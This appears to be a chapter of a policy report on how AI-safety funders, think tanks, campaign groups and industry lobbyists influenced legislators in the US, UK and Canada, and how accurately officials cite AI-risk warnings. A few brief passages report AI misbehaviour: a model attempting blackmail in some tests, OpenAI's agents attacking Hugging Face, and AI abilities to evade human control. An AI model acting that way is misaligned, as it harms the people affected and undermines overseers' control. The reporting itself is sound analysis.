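On 13 October 2023, less than two months before Schumer asked for p(doom) estimates, Politico published Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Bordelon reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

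Horizon fellows worked in offices that were important to AI law. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who ran the Insight Forums with Schumer, each had one. Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and at the Pentagon. Photographs from the closed forum of September 2023 show at least two Horizon fellows in the room.

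Open Philanthropy had also supported several organisations whose staff advise or warn officials.

| Recipient | Amount | When | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million | 2019 to 2021 | Researches technology policy and testifies to Congress |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | Develops AI models |
| RAND | $15.5 million | April and May 2023 | Researches AI and biosecurity, and advises officials |
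| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Published the extinction statement in May 2023 |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Places fellows |

Horizon has since received much more money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, records $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $14 million came through two charities that pass on money from donors they don't have to name, so outsiders can't tell how much of Horizon's budget comes from the couple.

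### The conflict-of-interest charge and the replies

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write rules for itself. Bordelon found many personal and financial ties that supported this claim. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board. The foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. The computer scientist Deborah Raji said the motive was to reduce competition, because only a few rich companies could cope with the paperwork if Congress made developers of advanced AI get a licence. Raji also thought that the emphasis on extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes.

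Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that such rules would burden the companies building the most powerful models, not smaller ones. That depended on which models Congress would choose to cover, which nobody knew in 2023. But Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing that June, which he would have been unlikely to do if the scheme was meant to enrich Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from the investment to charity, and in 2025 he transferred the stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his own charity.

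The suspicion about profit is thus fairly weak. But a funder can shape policy without profiting from it, and Open Philanthropy openly wanted governments to prepare for catastrophic risks. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, made a better objection. He thought paying through Horizon obscured where the fellows came from, and he wanted full disclosure.

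Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. He would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Bordelon had found a 2022 document in which the foundation said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but that fellows need not share any particular worldview. Both statements could be sincere, since a programme can attract mostly people who agree with its founders without screening anyone.

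The congressional offices gave replies of varying usefulness:

- Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides always supervised the fellow and that the senator decided policy.
- Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI, according to the senator's office.
- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science.
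- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the senator's plan for AI licences.
- Rounds's office did not answer.

Other people soon repeated the story, sometimes in stronger terms. Fortune (2023) wrote in its AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had not used the word "covertly". The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation in which Senator Ted Cruz cited the article by title.

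### From a think tank to a senator's soul

Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, is the best-documented case of a think-tank researcher taking a proposal to congressional staff. On 19 April 2023 he emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and that it was not a RAND report, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed to Bordelon that Alstott had sent the email and said the document had not been final.

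If Alstott counted correctly, the email shows that the plan reached many aides, but it doesn't show who they were or whether they read the plan. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their own framework that September. By then Sam Altman had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, so the senators had at least two possible sources for the idea.

Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 about existential risks from AI, especially through biological weapons. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Bordelon wrote that the message had made an impression on its intended audience.

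Romney's choice of verb suggests that he was already frightened. His prepared *Opening Statement* (2023), which he presumably had ready before the witnesses spoke, refers to risks to national security from AI. The subcommittee had titled the hearing "Examining Threats to National Security" and invited people who study threats. Greg Allen came from the think tank CSIS, Alstott from RAND and Dewey Murdick from CSET, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Two of the three worked for organisations with large grants from Open Philanthropy. It is also unclear whether superintelligence was what frightened Romney. In the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*, his office stressed his worry about attacks that people might carry out with AI.

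Think tanks get their research into the record by testifying. Murdick told senators in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023) that many of his ideas came from CSET's analysis. That June, he had appeared before the House Science Committee with Jason Matheny, who runs RAND and was CSET's first director. The other three witnesses in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) were a venture capitalist, the head of Hugging Face and a Harvard fellow in responsible AI. Committees tend to invite people who have published on the subject and can explain it in five minutes, and a large grant can fund many publications.

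RAND influenced the White House more directly. In October 2023, Matheny told colleagues that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The action was President Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October. In a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. He also cited a second Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. RAND's spokesperson had described these as initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

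Cruz was not a neutral reader, and he spent much of the letter accusing the administration of using AI safety as a cover for censorship. Six matching recommendations would also prove little on their own, because other experts were giving similar advice. Matheny's remark is stronger evidence and came from RAND itself, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy chose the recommendations. RAND says it has strict rules to stop funders from influencing its work, and its researchers may have held these opinions before the grants arrived.

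### The Washington Examiner's reports

The Washington Examiner wrote about Horizon again in 2025 and counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. Its reporting focused on export controls, which many effective altruists support. In an online profile, Horizon credited a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. Banks's office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

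That is suggestive at most. Republicans who worry about China had wanted tighter controls for years without help from effective altruists, and David Feith made the case to the Senate without mentioning AGI. A source close to Horizon said that some of its fellows doubted both the controls and effective altruism. The newspaper also reused Stretton's 2023 remarks without dating them, so a reader could mistake one criticism for two.

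In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) explains how Matheny, then in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets outside institutions lend people to the government. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government refunded it every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for it.

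Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The article conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them, which fits Buchanan's account of becoming convinced about AGI in 2020. But he was already at CSET by then, and nobody can say whether he would have reached the White House if he hadn't worked there.

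### Industry's fellows, trips and lobbyists

AI companies also help pay for congressional staff. In July 2023 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, suggested over dinner that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) send AI experts to Congress. By October, six were working in Senate offices. Wagstaff (2026), a machine-learning researcher who joined Mark Kelly's staff, was interviewed on 15 August, received an offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and Horizon added $150,000. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows, and Horizon says much the same about its own donors. Stretton told Bordelon that this arrangement was also a conflict of interest.

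Companies also invite aides to visit. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a trade group's non-profit arm flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and the guests included aides to the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. The Innovative Future Collective, a group that includes many AI lobbyists, has paid for visits to companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) lists Palantir and Anduril among the hosts. The public knows about these trips because aides must disclose them, but aides don't have to disclose phone calls with the same lobbyists.

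Stanford University offers training that looks more neutral. Its congressional boot camp ran from 10 to 12 August 2026. The programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 15 sessions on subjects such as chips, health care, robots and energy. None of the titles mentions AGI, superintelligence or extinction, though some sessions covered safety and AI agents. One session covered "strategic competition", and Condoleezza Rice and Jensen Huang, whose company sells most AI chips, were among the speakers at a dinner on "U.S.-led innovation". Raji, the critic of Open Philanthropy, spoke about governance.

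An aide who read only the session titles would probably expect to hear more about American leadership than about losing control of AI, though the talks may have differed. The organisers told the aides in their welcome note that lasting leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research, which Stanford has an interest in promoting.

Lobbying is the largest regular expense. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on it, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million, according to Transformer. Meta's spending that year was almost as large as the $30.1 million that funders gave Horizon over three years. These totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI. A lobbyist who visits an office twice a month may also well have less effect than a fellow who works there.

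The two networks also overlap. Horizon and Hammond's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, jointly ran a workshop in August 2026 for people considering careers in AI policy (La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026)). The foundation also helps sponsor a programme that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

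### Election money in 2026

Election spending is far larger than all of this. Innovation Council Action, a group close to President Trump, planned to spend more than $100 million on the 2026 midterms, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Leading the Future, which also opposes strict rules, had raised $50 million. Meta was supporting a separate group that expected to spend about $65 million, mainly on state races. Supporters of AI safety, including Mark Beall, also raise political money.

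Innovation Council Action has ranked lawmakers by how closely they follow Trump's AI agenda and was expected to use the scores in deciding where to spend. Its founder, Taylor Budowich, told Fox News that "America will win the AI race against China, period". A member who wants a good score has a reason to talk about the race even without a briefing on it, so threats of this kind can spread a scenario without persuading anyone.

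Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a donor to Leading the Future. In 2023 critics named OpenAI as a likely beneficiary of Open Philanthropy's influence, but by 2026 Brockman was helping to fund a campaign against the sort of rules that Open Philanthropy's grantees had proposed. That autumn, OpenAI itself was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. Inferring what a company wants from who once gave it money is therefore risky.

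### What would show that a broker caused a citation

The grants, placements, trips and lobbying bills are documented, but it is an inference that any of them caused a member to cite a particular scenario. Neither Bordelon nor the Washington Examiner identified a speech, question or clause of a bill that a Horizon fellow had written, and the reports on industry trips do not link the trips to particular remarks about China.

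A fellowship placement does not by itself show that a fellow brought an AI warning to a politician's attention. Horizon lists the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which held the June 2025 hearing on AI and China, among the places where its fellows have worked. It does not say when the fellow was there or what the job involved, so the listing does not establish that a fellow arranged for Beall to warn about superintelligence. Rounds had fellows from Horizon and the AAAS programme by late 2023, and took one from TechCongress in 2026. If he quotes a warning about AI, any of them could have supplied it, or it could have come from elsewhere.

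Drafts would show, in some cases, that a senator's speech began as a fellow's memo, either through the file history or through an unusual phrase or mistake that appears first in the memo and then in the speech. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so researchers would need a leak or the office's consent to see them. The act does apply to agencies, which is how the Buchanan papers came out. But agencies don't have to report borrowed staff to the government's personnel office, as Cruz complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024), so a researcher may not know which agency to ask.

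Horizon could help answer the question without opening anyone's files. Most of its fellows choose between several offers, so for most offices that gained a fellow, there should be another office that wanted the same person. Both offices were already interested in AI, which removes the main objection to comparing offices with and without fellows. A researcher could count how often each member raised loss of control in the year before the offer and the year after. If the members who got the fellow began to raise it more often and the others did not, the fellow would be the most likely reason. But the Examiner counted only about 15 congressional offices, so the difference would have to be large to distinguish it from chance.

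## How did a campaign group bring superintelligence before the UK Parliament?

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had no contacts in Parliament when it started approaching British politicians in late 2024. Its staff emailed politicians they had never met, explained the risk of extinction to those who agreed to a meeting, and asked them to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, and two peers had thanked ControlAI for its support as they opened debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords.

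### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's briefings of British politicians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she explains that she first looked for politicians already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she turned to cold emails. When nobody replied she wrote again, because busy people often answer whatever is at the top of their inbox. MPs typically have three to five staff, and some peers have none. She found that 80% to 85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Many were glad of a 45-minute briefing in which they could ask "silly questions".

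She began briefings by quoting the extinction statement and giving the politician the list of signatories to read. She avoided opening with the claim that AI might kill everyone, because the politician would ask how, and she felt she lacked the standing to persuade them on her own. She then explained how companies train AI systems and why they cannot fully control them. When some politicians objected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investors, she replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same.

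Guterres and von der Leyen had also relied on the signatories' authority, but García Martínez used it to get politicians to listen to an argument. She kept the argument short and memorable, since politicians who sign something must be able to explain to constituents why they did. She ended by asking for a signature and the name of a colleague who might be interested.

García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staff and MPs who saw the draft statement warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But the wording lets a politician sign while doubting that AI will kill anyone. It begins with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national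 and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

ControlAI's campaign statement does not ask for a ban, though the group argued for one in later conversations. The *Campaign Statement* page lists Baroness Kidron and Viscount Camrose among the supporters, but neither called for a ban when they spoke in the Lords on 8 January 2026.

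### What the 48.5% success rate counts

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), by lgonza (an online name) and a co-author, gives the fullest figures. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The writers disclosed all this and invited criticism.

Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. It employed between 9 and 15 people, about three of whom worked on parliamentary advocacy in Britain.

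About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and didn't already support it went on to sign. The rate excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting began, because a briefing can't have persuaded them. But it also excludes everyone who ignored the emails or turned down a meeting, and people who agree to a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably easier to persuade than those who don't. ControlAI says it approached every British lawmaker, and the 46 or so MPs who signed make up about 7% of the House of Commons.

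The totals also suggest that many signatures did not come from briefings. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new, uncommitted politicians, a rate of 48.5% would have produced only about 78 signatures, 47 short of the total. Some meetings were follow-ups or with staff, so the gap is probably larger. The authors credit emails from constituents with only five to ten signatures. Colleagues may account for many of the others, since García Martínez writes that once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing ControlAI to other politicians.

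She describes support as spreading "faster and faster" after that, but the signature count doesn't show this. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported that ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025. ControlAI had gained nearly eight a month on average until then, and it averaged at most five a month over the next five months. By that time, though, it was also asking its supporters for speeches and amendments, which the count doesn't include.

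### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The two authors compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Several of the eight are poor comparisons. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The Conservative Environment Network and Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, count politicians who belong to a group rather than those who signed a demand. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a group of MPs who wrote to a newspaper.

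The other three campaigns did ask MPs to back a specific measure. Zero Hour wants a climate and nature law, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a climate change law. The rates below are calculated from the authors' figures.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year | Staff on parliamentary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 | About 3 |
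| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 | 10 to 20 |

Counting only MPs, ControlAI gathered signatures no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. It does better if peers are included, with about 70 Westminster signatures a year to Zero Hour's 45, and better still with the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's rates are calculated from December 2024, but García Martínez says it began asking politicians to sign in September 2024, which would make the campaign 20 months old and lower all its rates by a fifth.

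The paper's best argument is that ControlAI's cause was unfamiliar. Voters and MPs had argued about Europe and the climate for years before those campaigns began, but when ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. This argument deserves some weight, but the cause was not entirely new to Westminster, because Rishi Sunak had quoted the extinction statement as prime minister a year earlier.

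They also rate ControlAI's request as more demanding than the parliamentary motion that MPs signed for the Big Ask, the campaign that led to the Climate Change Act 2008. That is arguable, since the request and the motion were both public and neither was binding. They acknowledge that the People's Pledge, which contributed to constitutional change, was a much bigger success than anything ControlAI has achieved so far.

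### The debate of 8 January 2026

Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, claims that the group's work "led to" two Lords debates. Lord Fairfax, who opened the first, thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech. But according to Hansard, he also told peers that he had spoken about the subject in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and again two years before the debate. ControlAI may well have influenced what he asked for and when, but he had been worried about the subject since long before the group existed.

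Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, came closest to agreeing with all of this. He wanted a prohibition until people knew how to control superintelligence, and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. (Alex Sobel's amendment NC12, which ControlAI helped to draft, proposed shutdown powers that March.)

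Baroness Harding suggested copying the committee that Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s. That committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos for research, when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Parliament could likewise decide what AI ought to do before anyone built the most dangerous kind.

Kidron was more worried that Britain would come to depend on a few American companies long before any dramatic accident. She cited a £240 million defence contract that the government had just awarded to Palantir, an American software company. She said AI would escape control because people had built systems for which nobody was responsible, not because it "suddenly becomes clever". Her account resembles the passive version of loss of control in the Lords Library's briefing for the debate.

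Baroness Bennett doubted that systems like today's chatbots would ever reach human-level intelligence. She talked instead about a power cut in Berlin that week, which had hit 45,000 households and four hospitals. The government was paying for a trial of AI flood warnings in Northumberland, and she pointed out that such a service would fail without electricity and data. She also thought people were too ready to treat a computer's judgement as infallible. These worries would still apply if Fairfax were wrong about superintelligence.

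The minister, Lord Leong, did not answer Fairfax's three requests directly. He said that some experts expected AGI by 2030, that nobody could be sure, and that the government would spend up to £15 million on research into keeping advanced AI controllable. He wanted to regulate most AI "at the point of use", so the medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this let the developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

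### The debate of 29 January 2026

Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group and said that a second debate within a month showed how much concern was growing. This was weaker evidence than she suggested, because ControlAI had helped the peers who opened both debates.

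Hunt's question forced the speakers to take a position on one policy, and they split evenly.

| Speaker | Moratorium? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt (Labour) | For | Rival countries agreed arms treaties in equally turbulent times |
| Lord Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) | For | Even a 1% risk of catastrophe would be unthinkable in aviation |
| Bishop of Hereford | For | Machines have intelligence without wisdom or love |
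| Baroness Foster (non-affiliated) | For | The risks cross borders, and Britain can bring countries together |
| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | For | Nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people |
| Baroness Neville-Jones (Conservative) | Desirable, but not yet possible | The Trump administration would probably obstruct it |
| Lord Tarassenko (crossbench) | Against | Nobody could enforce it |
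| Lord Patel (crossbench) | Against | It would not work, and AI may help to cure diseases |
| Lord Markham (Conservative) | Against acting alone | North Korea or al-Qaeda might get there first |
| Lord Stevenson (Labour) | Against suppressing superintelligence | Curiosity is part of human nature |

Most of the doubters accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous, and Neville-Jones spoke of a possible "catastrophe for humanity". But they disagreed with Hunt about whether a moratorium would work, so briefing more peers on the danger might not have won them over.

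Markham argued that superintelligence would take fewer resources to build than nuclear weapons and would be easier to hide. This is doubtful because, as Goldsmith had pointed out in the earlier debate, the most advanced systems depend on scarce chips in very large data centres. Al-Qaeda is therefore unlikely to build it. Markham also attacked a unilateral moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Tarassenko's objection is harder to answer, because Hunt compared the moratorium to the Chemical Weapons Convention without explaining how inspectors would find out that a government or company was cheating.

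Tarassenko, the engineer who had criticised Sunak's speech in 2023, wanted the government to deal with more immediate dangers first. He used a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, on which general-purpose AI was still at the lowest level. He expected the next generation of models to reach level two, and asked for a consultation on regulating them. He also wanted ministers to consider a law requiring companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models, which it does only by agreement. Stevenson told the House that he had written his speech himself, without consulting any other person or machine.

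Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium. She said the institute was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control, that most regulation should happen at the point of use, and that she could not speculate about new laws. Clement-Jones had already argued that regulating at the point of use would fail, because a regulator can't control how people use a system that is more intelligent than the regulator. She did not reply to that argument, and ended by saying that being competitive in AI would help keep Britain safe.

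### Who else was meeting ministers

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, technology companies were meeting ministers. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI in official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accounted for 314, or about five a week. In that department's meetings, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all non-industry groups together had 28. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments.

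The 530 meetings differ from ControlAI's 160 in the power of the politicians involved and the subjects discussed. Ministers decide what the government does, while backbenchers and peers can mostly only press ministers to act. The 530 meetings involved more than 50 organisations, and many were probably about investment, data centres or public services. A minister who discussed a new data centre with Google may have heard nothing about superintelligence. ControlAI's meetings were about one subject and usually ended with a request.

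Both counts are also incomplete. MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet, so nobody knows how many of them the companies briefed, though several told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. The ministerial records leave out meetings with special advisers, so they may miss contacts such as ControlAI's briefing of the Prime Minister's office, to which it also presented a draft bill. A fair comparison would count the same kind of meeting for both sides. Industry had far more meetings with ministers, but the figures needed to compare meetings with backbenchers don't exist.

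### The campaign to call superintelligence a security threat

In July 2026 Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, was leading a ControlAI campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*). The historian Yuval Noah Harari endorsed the campaign. It had "more than 125" backers, which suggests they were largely the politicians who had signed the earlier statement. That statement already described superintelligence as a security danger.

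Berger told Ahmed that she could hardly believe how little news coverage the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had received. She also complained that Britain relied completely on American and Chinese models, and said that success would include serious investment in British AI. A government could easily agree to that investment while doing nothing about superintelligence. She asked for "guardrails" to accompany formal recognition but did not describe them.

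The campaign's demands became more specific in September, when more than 70 MPs and peers, including Foster and Goldsmith, signed a letter asking Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said the bill was not the right approach. The letter had fewer signatories than the milder statement, which 93 people at Westminster had signed by May. Some of those who didn't sign the letter may not have had time, but others probably wanted regulation without a ban. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling in October to agree how far its own rules should go.

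### The hearings in Canada

ControlAI cited its British support when lobbying politicians elsewhere. On 26 January 2026 its founder, Miotti, told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that over 100 British lawmakers now supported action on superintelligence. He asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, build a coalition for an international ban, and prohibit its development at home. Fairfax had made almost the same three requests to the Lords 18 days earlier.

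The committee, which covers privacy and ethics, had already heard similar advice on 1 December from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who were introduced as the heads of Conjecture, an AI safety company (Canadian House of Commons, 2025). Both told the members about their links to ControlAI, which did not appear on the witness list. Leahy advised the group and Alfour had helped to found it.

Committee members took the warnings seriously but had other concerns. Gabriel Hardy asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped while others carried on. Alfour replied that no country could control a superintelligence, so Canada would lose nothing by not building one. Linda Lapointe found the testimony "very disturbing" and asked what Canada's own AI safety institute should measure. In January, Michael Barrett accepted that superintelligence was an existential problem for humanity, but wanted to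 deal first with chatbots that encourage suicide and with fake sexual images of real people.

In the impact report, Miotti also claims credit for the Canadian hearings. The committee adopted its motion to study AI on 17 September 2025, and the study covered AI's challenges in general. ControlAI's only staff member in Canada, Samuel Buteau, had probably started briefing politicians there just weeks before the motion. ControlAI's witnesses clearly brought superintelligence into the hearings, but the hearings might have happened without the group.

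By the spring of 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators. Its Canadian statement goes further than the British one by calling for an international ban on superintelligence. Martin Champoux, one of the listed supporters, signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, so the number of names listed does not match the number of politicians ControlAI had persuaded. Leahy testified again on 15 April, this time to a committee of the Senate of Canada (2026) and as ControlAI's US director. ControlAI also gave evidence to the House industry committee, which held its last meeting on AI on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn, according to Nello Giuliani of Mines Action Canada.

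## How accurately do officials repeat the scenarios they cite?

Several speakers at the June 2025 House hearing on China overstated the AI warnings they cited, as did Lord Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith. Representative Jill Tokuda and the British minister Lord Leong understated theirs. Some speakers dropped a condition, and others changed a number, a date or the people involved.

| Speaker | What changed | Kind of change | Effect on the claim |
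|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfax | Ended the extinction statement before pandemics and nuclear war | Lost condition | Slightly stronger |
| Goldsmith | Called a statement from May 2023 recent | Date | Slightly stronger |
| Fairfax | Applied odds of a catastrophe to the destruction of humanity | Number | Stronger |
| Tokuda | Applied an unemployment forecast to white-collar jobs | Number | Weaker |
| Krishnamoorthi | Left out why a scientist wanted a bunker | Lost condition | Stronger |
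| Beall (a witness) | Turned one scientist's plan into purchases by several people | Actor | Stronger |
| Dunn | Left out that a model tried blackmail only in some tests | Lost condition | Slightly stronger |
| Leong | Left out the idea that AI may evade human control | Lost condition | Weaker |

These cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because they come from one hearing and one Lords debate and were chosen because they differ from their sources in ways worth discussing. Accurate citations attract less notice. For example, Baroness Ritchie told the Lords that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement about extinction, and all three names are on it. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to check a random sample of citations from all AI debates and hearings.

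### The extinction statement

In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the call to make extinction from AI a global priority ends with the words "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fairfax left out the comparison and ended at "global priority". ControlAI's British campaign text ends at the same point and credits the warning to "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies", which is almost exactly how Fairfax described the signatories. ControlAI had helped him with the speech, so the shortened version probably came from its text rather than the original.

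Fairfax lost a frightening comparison when he left out those ten words, but he also dropped the word "other", which places AI among several dangers. He went straight on to say that extinction from AI should be "the global priority". He made clear that this was his own opinion, so he did not misrepresent the signatories, but peers would have seen how much further he was going if they had heard the full sentence. The cut hardly affects his case for banning superintelligence, which rests on the risk of extinction, not on how that risk compares with others.

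Some people have strengthened the comparison with nuclear war. An English text for ControlAI's German campaign states that experts have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". (It also names Canada, not Germany, as the country that should negotiate an international ban, presumably because someone copied it from the Canadian campaign.) The signatories had asked for AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, which doesn't mean they thought the two were equally dangerous. Someone could think an AI disaster much less likely than a nuclear one and still want governments to work on both.

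António Guterres made the same change in June 2023, but he was not the first. The Center for AI Safety had put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its own press release. The same day, Roose (2023) called it a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars" in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. A speechwriter working from either could have exaggerated the statement without meaning to.

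Goldsmith read out the whole sentence correctly but told peers that hundreds of experts had signed it "recently", when they had signed it more than two and a half years earlier. Calling it recent suggests that the experts were alarmed by the AI systems of 2025. The mistake only slightly weakens his argument, because the signatories were mainly worried about systems that did not exist yet.

He was less careful with the open letter of March 2023, which he said called for a moratorium on "the next generation of AI until we know more about it". The letter had asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies had released many such systems by January 2026, so peers could easily have thought that Elon Musk and the other signatories wanted to stop models that were still to come.

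### Amodei's 10% to 25%

Fairfax said that the head of Anthropic had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. Dario Amodei gave that range in an October 2023 interview, but for the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes him. That broader category could include a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, or a permanent dictatorship. If, say, a fifth of such catastrophes killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 2% to 5%.

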